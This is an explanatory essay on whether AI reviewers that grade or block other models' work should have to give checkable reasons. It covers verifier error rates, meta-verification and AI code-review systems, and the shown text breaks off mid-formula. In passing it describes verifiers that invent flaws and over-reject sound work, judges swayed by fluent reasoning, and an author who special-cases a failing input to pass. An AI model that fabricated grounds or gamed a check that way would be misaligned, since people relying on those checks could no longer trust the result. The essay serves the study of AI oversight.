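# Should AI Reviewers Have to Give Reasons When They Reject Another Model's Work?

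## How AI reviewers reject work, and what counts as a reason

An AI reviewer is a model or program that passes or rejects the output of another model. Developers of large language models use reviewers during training to mark far more answers than people could read. Companies also use them on working systems, where a reviewer may decide whether code goes into a product. Some reviewers return only their decision, called a verdict. Others attach a reason, which may be a single word or an input on which the rejected program fails.

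People who build and study AI reviewers disagree about whether a reviewer should have to give reasons when it rejects work. Some think a rejection should count only if it comes with specific grounds that someone else can check. Others think reasons are unnecessary because what matters is how often the reviewer is wrong, which can be measured directly. A third group thinks developers should instead build the score so that people can see what went into it. Much of the disagreement depends on what the reviewers return and what happens to the work they reject.

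### Kinds of reviewer

The simplest AI reviewer, an answer checker, extracts the final answer from a response, tidies its format and compares it with an answer key. A second kind runs a program against unit tests (small trials with known correct results) or passes a formal proof to proof-checking software such as Lean. Both kinds return a one or a zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the mistakes such reviewers make. A reviewer that decides whether an answer, proof or program is correct is usually called a verifier, and it may itself be a language model.

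A reward model scores another model's output, and developers use the score to train that model. They usually build the reward model from people's choices between pairs of answers. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so a low score at least points to a particular step. A model judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare outputs, and it returns whatever the prompt specifies. A critic describes an output's flaws in words. OpenAI trained a critic for code and reported in December 2025 that it found more of the real faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run the code.

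Reviewers often return less information than they have. When a program fails a unit test, the test log contains the input, the wrong output and the expected output, which is about as good a reason as anyone could want. The training process then reduces this to a score of zero. A reward model produces no such log, so anyone who wants a reason has to get it another way.

### What follows a rejection

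In training, a rejection lowers a reward. Reinforcement learning is a method in which a model produces answers, receives a reward for each and shifts towards whatever earned more. In one common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets an "advantage" relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

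Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely in future and those with a negative advantage less likely. Gupta and Joshi point out that a checker which compares strings of text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Suppose the correct answer to a question is one half, and a model answers "1/2", "0.5" and two wrong values. A correct checker gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which produce advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the checker instead compares the text with the answer key "1/2", the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58, so training discourages "0.5" exactly as much as each wrong answer. If the checker rejected all four, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

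A reviewer can also work as a filter. The system generates several candidate answers, the reviewer discards those it rejects, and the user sees one of the rest. Wrongly discarding a sound candidate does little harm if another sound one remains, but if it was the only one, the user can't get a sound answer. These mistakes may be most common on problems with the fewest sound candidates. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, one verifier that worked without an answer key rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

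In software development, AI reviewers check pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a shared code base. A rejection blocks the changes from being merged until the author revises them or someone with authority overrules the reviewer. AI reviewers also check the actions of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands. Here a rejection stops an action before it happens. OpenAI, for example, uses a separate model to approve or deny actions that its coding agent tries to take outside its sandbox.

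These settings differ in whether anyone would read a reason for the rejection. Whoever submits a pull request that gets blocked, human or model, will normally try again and can use a reason. In training and filtering, a reason goes unread unless the developer arranges for it to be read.

### Two kinds of mistake

A reviewer can reject sound work, a false rejection, or pass faulty work, a false acceptance. Suppose that it examines 1,000 programs, of which 800 are sound:

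| | Passes | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound programs | 720 | 80 (false rejections) | 800 |
| Faulty programs | 30 (false acceptances) | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The false rejection rate is 80 out of 800, or 10%, and the false acceptance rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. An author whose work was rejected will care more about the share of rejections that are mistaken, which is 80 out of 250, or 32%. That share also depends on how often the authors write sound programs. If 960 of the 1,000 programs were sound and the error rates stayed the same, the reviewer would reject 96 sound programs and 34 faulty ones, so almost three quarters of its rejections would be wrong. A rejection without reasons therefore deserves less trust as the work under review gets better, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

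The literature uses inconsistent terms for false rejections. Gupta and Joshi call a false rejection a "false negative" because they treat a pass as the positive result. When finding a bug is the positive result, the same mistake is a "false positive".

Whether a reviewer more often passes wrong work or rejects correct work depends on the kind of reviewer. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, answer checkers for mathematics hardly ever pass a wrong answer, but they reject on average between 7% and 14% of right ones. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, most of them written in an unexpected language, format or notation. Test suites tend to err the other way, since a faulty program passes if no test touches the fault. Language models used as verifiers also lean towards acceptance. One passed 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of 500 mathematics problems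 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In another study, however, a reward model called AceMath-7B-RM passed just 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

### Five levels of reason

Consider a model that has to write a function for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. Euclid's method replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b, and repeats this until the remainder is zero. The model submits:

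```
1  def gcd(a, b):
2      while b != 0:
3          a = b
4          b = a % b
5      return a
```

Line 3 overwrites a before line 4 has used it. Line 4 therefore divides b by itself, the remainder is zero, and the loop stops after one pass with the function's second argument as the result. For 12 and 6 this happens to be right, and a careless test suite would let it through. For 18 and 12 the function returns 12, when the answer is 6. A reviewer could reject it in any of these ways:

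| Level | What the reviewer returns | What someone else can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare no | "Reject." | Nothing beyond the verdict |
| 2. Category label | "Logic error." | Whether the function has any such error, anywhere |
| 3. Free text | "The function does not implement Euclid's method properly and may give wrong results for some inputs." | Little, without reviewing the function afresh |
| 4. Claim tied to a line | "Line 3 overwrites a before line 4 uses its old value." | The claim itself, by reading two lines |
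| 5. Claim with a failing input | "gcd(18, 12) returns 12 and should return 6." | The claim itself, by running the function once |

The important step is from level 3 to level 4. A reviewer that had found nothing could still write the level 3 sentence about this function or a correct one, and nobody could detect this without redoing the review. Levels 4 and 5 are checkable grounds, meaning that someone other than the reviewer can find them true or false. The failing input at level 5 is a witness, which is evidence that comes with the ground and lets others test it. Here, others can do this without knowing the right answer, because 12 does not divide 18 and so cannot be a common divisor.

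The levels are ordered by how easily someone can check the reason, which is not quite the order of usefulness. The failing input proves that the function is wrong, but an author would also like the claim about line 3, which shows where the error is. The highest level isn't available for every kind of work. In a proof, the number of the faulty step can serve as the witness, but a dull essay has no failing input, and the best a reviewer can do may be to quote the dull sentences.

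### Three questions about any reason

We can ask whether a reason is true, whether it decided the verdict, and whether the author can act on it. These questions are easy to confuse because a good reason in ordinary life tends to meet all three tests, but an AI reviewer's reason can meet one and fail another.

When a reason can be checked, its truth is the easiest thing about it to settle. Suppose the reviewer had written that the loop runs forever when b is zero. That is false, because the loop never starts when b is zero. But the function is still faulty, so the verdict would be correct even though the reason is false. Refuting a reason therefore does not show that the work is sound.

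Suppose the reviewer is a language model that tends to reject any code with one-letter variable names. When someone asks it for a reason, it looks over the function and reports the fault in line 3. The reason is true but had nothing to do with the rejection. A faithful reason is one that actually produced the verdict. A rough test is to repair line 3, leave everything else alone and submit the function again. If the reviewer still rejects it, the overwritten variable was at most part of the reason for the first rejection. Faithfulness is rarely in doubt for a program that runs tests, because the failed test produces the zero. When a language model writes both a verdict and a reason, it is always uncertain whether the reason is faithful. Some developers have the model write the evidence first. *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the software company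 Vercel in April 2026, describes the company's reviewer, which quotes evidence from the change, then gives a rationale and finally assigns a risk level. That order lets the evidence shape the verdict but doesn't guarantee that it will.

A reason such as "logic error" may be both true and faithful without helping the author find the fault. A failing input helps more, but an author trying only to pass could add a special case that returns 6 for 18 and 12 without fixing line 3.

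A single rejection can be upheld if the stated reason is true and serious, whatever led the reviewer to reject the work. But this does not show that the reviewer is fair. A reviewer could look harder for faults in one model's work than in another's, give a true reason every time, and still treat the two models unequally.

### Code review in late 2026

AI reviewers have most visibly gained authority over finished work in code review. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* (2026) reports that its Copilot reviewer had completed over 60 million reviews, after growing tenfold in less than a year. More than one in five code reviews on GitHub involved an agent. The human reviewers they are displacing often gave no reasons either. Vercel found that people had approved over half of its pull requests without a comment.

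Until September 2026, Copilot could only advise on pull requests. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that its approval can now count towards the number a project requires before a merge. The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels the approval. If Copilot judges that a pull request is not ready, that alone does not block the merge, and a human colleague can still supply the missing approval.

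Meta's system, RADAR, merges some code changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Most changes written by AI must pass three layers. First, fixed rules exclude certain code, such as anything open-source. A machine-learned score then estimates how likely the change is to cause trouble, and only changes below a set risk percentile continue. Finally, a language model reads the code and sorts what it finds into safe signals, such as the removal of dead code, and risk signals, such as a logic error or a security hole. It approves the change only if everything it finds falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10, and a single risk signal sends the change to a person.

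On the five-level scale, a risk signal is a category label, and the risk score is a bare no with a number attached. The language model can also comment on particular lines, but Adams and colleagues describe this as separate from the decision to accept or reject. Thin reasons do less harm here than elsewhere because a person reviews the changes RADAR turns down. They still cause delay and take up people's attention, and the paper gives no way to estimate how much. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as frequent, which is impressive even given that RADAR selects low-risk changes. But both figures concern faulty work that was accepted. About 204,000 of the changes RADAR reviewed did not merge through it, and the paper does not measure how many of those were sound.

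The approach has since spread to open source. In May, the project behind PyTorch, a machine-learning library that began at Meta, set out a plan to rebuild RADAR for its own use (PyTorch, 2026). The new tool would approve pull requests only from maintainers who already had approval rights. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the tool, named GreenLight, was approving maintainers' pull requests by November.

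Anthropic's Claude Code team, whose coding agent writes about 90% of its own code, ties rejection to specific complaints. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a process in which several agents search each pull request for bugs, verifiers vote on every finding, and the findings that survive are ranked by severity. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must also approve. RADAR can refuse a change on a score alone, but these reviewers block a change only on a named finding that other models have already examined. How much the vote adds depends on how independent the voters are, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes. From June to September, the team's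 merges more than doubled and the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%, although, as at Meta, reverts reflect only the faults in changes that were merged.

Anthropic began selling a similar product, Claude Ship, in November. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) covers its beta launch, and *Anthropic Launches Claude Ship for GitHub Pull Request Review and Fixes* (Razzaq, 2026) describes its three agents, which review, fix and approve pull requests. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs up to seven specialised reviewers on a change, under a coordinator that approves clean code and blocks a merge over serious problems.

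Every pull request at OpenAI goes through an AI security scan, and one with a flagged problem cannot merge, according to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on the company's coding agent Codex. He described the policy on the podcast The Pragmatic Engineer, as reported in Chinese by 龙 in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), which summarizes The New Stack's September coverage of the policy, reports that the block takes effect without human intervention. Sottiaux considers the company's review models superhuman on correctness and security, and wants people to spend their time discussing what a change is for, preferably before anyone writes it. If they do, the main reader of a reviewer's reasons will be the author of the blocked change, which may well be another model.

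## The view that a rejection should count only if its grounds can be checked

On this view, an AI reviewer's rejection counts only if the reviewer gives a reason that can be checked and turns out to be true. Otherwise, the work passes or goes to another reviewer, however confident the first one was. A reviewer can still be wrong under this rule, but only about something specific, such as line 3 of a function, where other people or models can catch the mistake.

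### Why a verdict might not be enough

A verdict can be right by luck. A reviewer that rejects half of all proofs at random will reject half of the faulty ones. If it also had to name the faulty step and guessed from ten steps, it would get both right on one faulty proof in twenty. A correct ground is therefore much better evidence that the reviewer found the fault than a correct verdict alone.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, tested how often AI reviewers reach the right verdict on poor grounds. They collected 888 university-level mathematics proofs written by models. Experts marked the first fatal error in each faulty proof, along with any smaller errors that an author could easily repair. One proof tries to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle but not that a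 shortest curve exists, and this gap, in step 9, is fatal. Step 5 has a smaller error, a mixed-up sign convention, and a reviewer that rejected the proof because of it would reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

Kong and colleagues' scoring scheme gives half marks to a reviewer that correctly rejects a proof but misses the fatal error. Finding the fatal error but missing lesser ones earns 0.75, finding all the errors that matter earns full marks, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort rejected 73.3% of the faulty proofs but scored 55.1 out of 100 once the grounds counted too, so its correct rejections earned about three quarters of the available marks on average. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% of the faulty proofs, but its grounds were usually good, and those rejections earned 92% of the available marks.

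A specific ground is also often easier to check than the whole work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested critics on a logic puzzle. The solver gets a list of clauses, each with three parts joined by "or", and must choose true-or-false values that make every clause true. Finding such values can take an enormous search. Suppose a model answers that a and f are false and g is true, and a critic points to the clause "not g, or f, or a". All three parts are false, so a reader can confirm that the answer is wrong without looking at any other clause. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, make the same point about a fifty-page proof. A reader may be unable to confirm the whole proof but still able to check whether one disputed step follows from the step before it.

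This isn't true of every task. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, where an objection to the plan may raise economic questions as hard as the original question.

A checker can be weaker than the reviewer when the reviewer's grounds are easy to check. This is the view's main appeal to people who worry about supervising models more capable than themselves. In Kong and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b rejected only 38.7% of the faulty proofs as a reviewer, but when it graded other reviewers' grounds, its grades agreed with human experts' 96.7% of the time. However, it had the experts' notes on each proof, which a checker in ordinary use would not have.

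### From self-critique to CriticGPT

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to summarize some aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. In one example, a summary wrongly placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique identified the setting as a video game. People who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in a summary than people who worked alone. The researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, which readers found 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The summary's author accepted as valid 73% of the criticisms readers made without help and 71% of those they made with it, so the model's critiques had not simply led readers to report flaws that weren't there.

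The researchers then compared the model's ability to produce a good answer, detect a flawed one and describe the flaw. For production, they measured the average quality of a single answer. For detection, the model wrote two answers and its own flaw detector chose between them. For description, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the answer with the less serious flaw was chosen. If a model could describe every flaw it detected, the last two methods should do about equally well. Choosing by detector gave better answers on summaries and the logic puzzle, while choosing by critique gave better answers on addition and reading comprehension.

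The gap between detecting flaws in summaries and describing them did not shrink as the models grew. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short account of the work, concluded that the models know about some problems they "can't or don't articulate". This counts against the view that only checkable grounds should count, because a reviewer held to it would have to drop some correct rejections. But Saunders and colleagues also suggest that the detector may have recognized a writer's style and guessed that this writer's summaries tended to be poor. A rejection on that basis would be right about the particular summary only by luck, and the rule should exclude it.

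OpenAI applied the idea to code in 2024 with CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. For part of the training, people inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the trainers knew what a good critique should find. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it caught alone and reported fewer false ones, because they could check its complaints and drop those that were wrong.

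### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards true grounds

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave this checking job to a model. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a system that writes and grades proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, where there is no answer key and proof-checking software such as Lean can't be used directly. Its verifier reads a proof, writes an analysis of any flaws and ends with a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a broadly sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the first version of the verifier learned to match them:

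reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|)

The format term is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 if it doesn't. If the experts gave a proof 0, a verifier that also gives it 0 earns the full reward whether it found the real gap or made one up, because the formula doesn't measure whether the flaws are real. Training on this reward therefore doesn't discourage the verifier from inventing flaws.

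Shao and colleagues' remedy was meta-verification, a second check of whether the flaws exist and justify the score. Mathematicians first graded a set of the verifier's analyses on these points, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then trained another model, the meta-verifier, to reproduce the grades. It has to write down what is wrong with an analysis before it grades it. Its grade then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

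reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|) × meta-verifier's grade

For a proof that the experts scored 0, the change works like this, assuming the format is correct:

| Verifier's response | Meta-verifier's grade | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores it 0 and names real flaws | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores it 0 on partly sound grounds | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Scores it 0 and invents the flaws | 0 | 1 | 0 |
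| Scores it 1 and names no flaws | Any | 0 | 0 |

Because the terms multiply, a right score can't make up for invented flaws, and good grounds can't make up for a badly wrong score.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training. However, the meta-verifier graded them, and its grades had also been the reward in training, so some of the rise may come from analyses that suit this particular grader. Fresh grades from mathematicians would be stronger evidence. Asking for true grounds made the verifier neither better nor worse at predicting the experts' scores.

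DeepSeek came closest to the strict rule in its method for labelling new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof several times. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the analysis counts as confirmed only if most of the checks agree with it. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw is confirmed, the proof gets full marks, no matter how many times the verifier rejected it. The remaining proofs are sent to human experts or discarded. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

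### Meta-verification after DeepSeek

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) describes a system from the company Superficial Labs for training models to meet written requirements. The system uses the same three-part reward and also checks issues one at a time, keeping only those whose meta-verifier score passes a threshold. Ball reports that verifiers invented issues 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% of the time with it. These are a developer's figures for its own method, but they are easier to interpret than DeepSeek's average grade because they directly measure the problem people are worried about, invented issues.

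Kong and colleagues also found that rewarding a verifier for its grounds somewhat improved its verdicts. They trained one verifier on a reward for correct verdicts and another on a reward that also depended on how well its grounds matched the experts'. The first rejected 67.3% of faulty proofs and the second 72.1%, while they accepted almost the same share of valid proofs. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the difference comes to four or five proofs at most. An improvement is still plausible, because having to find the real error during training might make a verifier better at finding errors.

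Nvidia used meta-verification in training its system for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that 52,016 of the 414,890 examples used to fine-tune one of its models were checks of this kind. The system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. During the contest, however, it did not require a rejection to have valid grounds. Two versions of the model each judged a proof eight times, and the search accepted the proof only if it received full marks all sixteen times, so a single objection could block a proof even if the flaw was imaginary.

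Moshkov and colleagues later audited this rule on 300 proofs, most of them difficult, using three models from other companies as the standard. It accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. That trade-off is sensible for a search, because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or still submit it if nothing better turns up, whereas a false acceptance ends the search with a bad proof. It would be terrible for pull requests, because each false rejection takes up an author's time and nobody has hundreds of spare versions of the same change.

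### A critique as a claim with a witness

Marro and colleagues built a protocol on this view to compare models on questions so hard that people can't write the answer key or follow a whole answer. Under the protocol, an answer counts as correct unless a critic shows that something specific is wrong with it.

They define a critique as a claim together with a witness, which must be enough for a checker to decide the claim. A critic can make three kinds of claim:

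- **Incorrectness.** The answer contains a particular error. The witness might be a counterexample or a contradiction between two lines.
- **Ill-posedness.** The question itself is defective. The witness might be two readings of the question that lead to different answers.
- **Obscurity.** Nobody can check the answer with reasonable effort, because it leaves out or fails to explain something important. The witness is the gap, such as a symbol that the answer never defines.

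The checker has a fixed limit on effort and returns upheld, rejected or unresolved. Marro and colleagues require it to be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness. If the checker is sound, an upheld incorrectness claim proves that the answer is wrong. An answer that survives its critics may still have a fault that a better critic would find.

In the experiment, eight models each wrote a question in 44 areas of mathematics and answered one another's questions. A question entered the contest only if its author's answer survived criticism from all the other models. The author then criticized the other models' answers, and the two sides could debate a claim for up to five turns each. The models not involved in the dispute judged it. Their decision stood if it was unanimous. Otherwise, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided.

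The contest produced 1,819 answers, and the critics challenged 618 of them. The judges unanimously upheld 566 of the challenges, and 44 went to people. Critics won 671 rounds, including 78 in which the other model gave no answer, so 593 of the challenges (96%) succeeded. The resulting ranking of the models agreed fairly well with their scores in three mathematics competitions.

Marro and colleagues also looked for errors that the critics had missed. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, decide whether pairs of surviving answers to the same question could both be true. In 160 of 3,779 pairs, they could not, so at least one answer was wrong. The share of contradictory pairs was 14% to 18% when one answer came from GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and at most 0.4% among the four strongest models. These figures are a lower bound, since two answers with the same mistake do not contradict each other.

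The evidence that weak judges suffice is limited. The ranking hardly changed when any of the eight models, including GPT-3.5, replaced the human adjudicators, but it had little room to change because people had decided only 44 of the disputes over answers and the model judges had already agreed on the rest. Most of the claims were also true, so a judge who tends to agree with the critic would usually be right. A harder test would give weak judges many plausible but false claims.

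### A claim upheld and a claim dismissed

One dispute concerned operators, a kind of mathematical function that can have characteristic numbers called eigenvalues. The answer used the name "trace norm" for one measure of an operator's size, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The critic objected that this formula gives the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. For these operators, the trace norm is the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. With eigenvalues 3 and 4, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is 5 and the trace norm is 7, so the answer had confused two quantities. A judge can settle this by looking up two definitions, without following the rest of the answer.

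The author conceded the error, which under the protocol confirms the claim. Five of the six model judges upheld the claim. The sixth, GPT-3.5, wrote that the critique was valid and then voted for the author. Its explanation lets readers see that the vote was a slip, whereas a bare vote would have looked like an ordinary disagreement about mathematics.

The instructions to the judges include an example of a claim that fails. A critic says that an answer never proves continuity, and the author replies that the proof is in line 3. The complaint is easy to refute because it is specific. The judge reads line 3, finds the proof and dismisses the claim.

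The instructions also cover a critic who is right that an answer is faulty but wrong about the fault. Suppose the critic calls a proof circular when it actually omits a case. The judges must dismiss the claim, and the faulty answer wins the round. This result follows directly from the view and is the hardest part of it to accept. An occasional undeserved point matters little in a contest between models, but in a product the same rule would allow the faulty work to be released.

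The tradeoff can be quantified using the earlier example, in which the reviewer examined 800 sound programs and 200 faulty ones. Suppose a checker dismisses four fifths of the reviewer's rejections of sound programs because the faults named do not exist. Suppose it also dismisses a tenth of the rejections of faulty programs, because the reviewer named the wrong fault or the checker made a mistake.

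| | Every rejection counts | Only upheld rejections count |
|---|---|---|
| Sound programs rejected | 80 | 16 |
| Faulty programs passed | 30 | 47 |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 32% | 9% |

Authors would be much better off, but 17 more faulty programs would pass. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a faulty program can do. If the harm could be serious, dismissing the ground for a rejection should lead to a fresh review rather than a pass. This relaxes the strict rule slightly but keeps most of its benefit, because a rejection based on a false ground still doesn't stand.

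### Faults that have no witness

One objection is that some real faults, such as dull prose, have no witness. An experienced engineer may also distrust a change to a payment system without being able to point to a bug. Marro and colleagues limit their protocol to fields in which wrong answers generally have witnesses, and they warn against applying it to creative writing or ethics. Saunders and colleagues add that readers with different tastes may never agree that a piece of writing is free of flaws.

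Ball answers that most of these judgments stop being subjective once someone states the standard. He had five people assess 500 model outputs and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa was 0.42 when they judged whether an output was good medical advice, 0.73 when they judged whether the advice kept to approved drugs and flagged known dangers, and 0.98 when they ran a written policy as a program and reported the result.

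The first increase in agreement is useful evidence that a vague standard causes some of the disagreement, but the second shows little more than that people can read the same program's output. In both cases, the question also changed. Writing the standard down gives the reviewer something checkable to say, but the standard may leave out the fault that mattered. Advice can recommend only the approved drugs, mention every known danger and still be bad. Ball accepts that beauty, novelty and humour cannot be reduced to rules of this kind.

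The obscurity claim is a more promising answer for vague risk. An engineer who can't show that the payment code is wrong may be able to show that no test covers a payment that fails halfway. That ground can be checked, although it does not prove there is a bug. The objection is that the author has not yet given anyone enough reason to trust the change, and the author can respond by adding the test.

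Almost any piece of work leaves something out, so a reviewer can give a ground that is specific and true but still no reason to reject the work. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness. The model often treated conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation as real errors. Marro and colleagues tell their judges to dismiss claims about minor matters. Any version of the rule needs a similar test of importance, which brings back some of the judgment that witnesses were supposed to replace.

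None of this helps much with complaints about dull prose, since a reader who likes a sentence the reviewer finds dull hasn't made a mistake. A model may also detect faults it can't put into words, as in the early experiments on summaries, although some newer reward models write a critique before they score an answer and may express more of them. For faults like these, it seems better to let the reviewer rank the work, advise the author or call in a person than to let it block the work by itself. A strict rule would ignore these complaints completely, which is hard to defend when they are often right.

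### Who checks the checker?

If nobody should trust a reviewer's word, the checker's word may not deserve trust either. A meta-verifier is also a language model, and it can confirm an invented flaw or dismiss a real one. Adding another model to check the meta-verifier doesn't solve the problem, because that model would need checking too.

Part of the reply is that the chain of checks can end. If the ground is a failing input, running the program on it settles the matter. In Marro and colleagues' protocol, a person settles any claim the judges disagree on. DeepSeek's meta-verifier learned from mathematicians' grades, so its authority comes from them, although it also checked proofs that no mathematician had graded. Shao and colleagues also argue that each check is easier than the one before, since deciding whether a reported flaw is real takes less skill than finding it.

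Imperfect checks are also worth having, provided they fail on different cases. In Ball, the rate of invented issues fell from 19% to 4%, which suggests that one check removes about four fifths of them. A second check that was equally good and independent of the first would leave less than 1%. If the second check missed the same issues as the first, the rate would stay at 4%, and the agreement between the two checks would make people more confident for no good reason.

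Moshkov and colleagues found shared blind spots of this kind. Their own verifiers and a jury of models from other companies, which graded the proofs afterwards, both put the system's Olympiad score at about 32 points, while the official human graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which both sets of models had given credit to proofs that earned only one point each. Using models from several companies had not made the checks independent.

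In the same team's later audit, one accepted proof received full marks in all 24 judgments from three versions of the model. The proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample showed that its conclusion was false. That counterexample outweighed all 24 judgments, but a rule about the grounds for rejection could not have produced the counterexample, because none of the judgments rejected the proof.

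## The view that reviewers should be judged by their error rates, not their explanations

Some developers want to know only a reviewer's false acceptance and false rejection rates, which count mistakes like the false proof that passed all 24 judgments. They accept unexplained verdicts if both rates are low enough, and they don't think a good explanation makes up for a high rate of either error.

### Why the rates might be enough

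In training, a reward of zero has the same effect whether or not the reviewer explains it. How well the model learns depends on how often the zeros were deserved. Developers can measure this by giving the reviewer work that people have already marked and counting its mistakes.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a reviewer from their own company, FuturixAI, that returns only a probability that an answer is correct, with no explanation. They first calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers, so that about 80% of the answers it scored at 0.8 would be right. They then used its scores as the only reward in training a small model on mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on a standard 500-problem test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards added less than a percentage point.

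The reviewer did less well when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems the small model usually failed. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, when only 17% were. The model trained with the reviewer reached 74.1%, against 75.3% with the answer key. That difference may be chance, but the reviewer was clearly overconfident. They found this by comparing its scores with the answer key, without any explanations to read.

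Writing explanations also takes computation. Even this short experiment needed 25,600 verdicts, and a reviewer that writes several paragraphs for each can use more computation than the model whose work it reviews.

Readers may also trust a fluent explanation more than they should. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that one model judge passed 63.8% of answers when it saw only the answers and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning behind them, although only about 36% were right. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from about 57% to 91%. This evidence is indirect, because the reasoning supported an answer rather than a rejection, and the reader was a model. But a fluent, mistaken reason might sway a person or model checking a rejection in the same way.

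### The reward gap

The error-rate view has a mathematical result behind it. Suppose a reviewer gives a reward of 1 when it passes an answer and 0 when it rejects one. Let *a* be its false acceptance rate and *r* its false rejection rate. A right answer passes with probability 1 − *r*, so that is its expected reward. A wrong answer passes with probability *a*, so its expected reward is *a*. The difference between them is what training can learn from:

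reward gap = (1 − r) − a = 1 − a − r

The reviewer in the earlier example passed 15% of faulty programs and rejected 10% of sound ones, so sound programs receive an average reward of 0.90 and faulty ones 0.15. GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, so the 0.15 that faulty programs receive cancels out. In a large group where half the programs are sound, the average advantage of a sound program exceeds that of a faulty one by 2 with a perfect reviewer and by about 1.5 with this one. The model therefore still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

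The table applies the formula to some reviewers whose error rates have been measured. The figures for mathematics come from Gupta and Joshi's survey. Those for web agents, which carry out tasks on websites, come from *AgentProofBench* (2026).

| Reviewer | False acceptance | False rejection | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model verifier, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
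| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Model-written checking programs, web agents | 3.5% | 22.2% | 0.74 |
| Model judge, web agents | 31.7% | 1.4% | 0.67 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what the gap does over a whole training run. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In their simplified model of GRPO, *p* changes at this rate:

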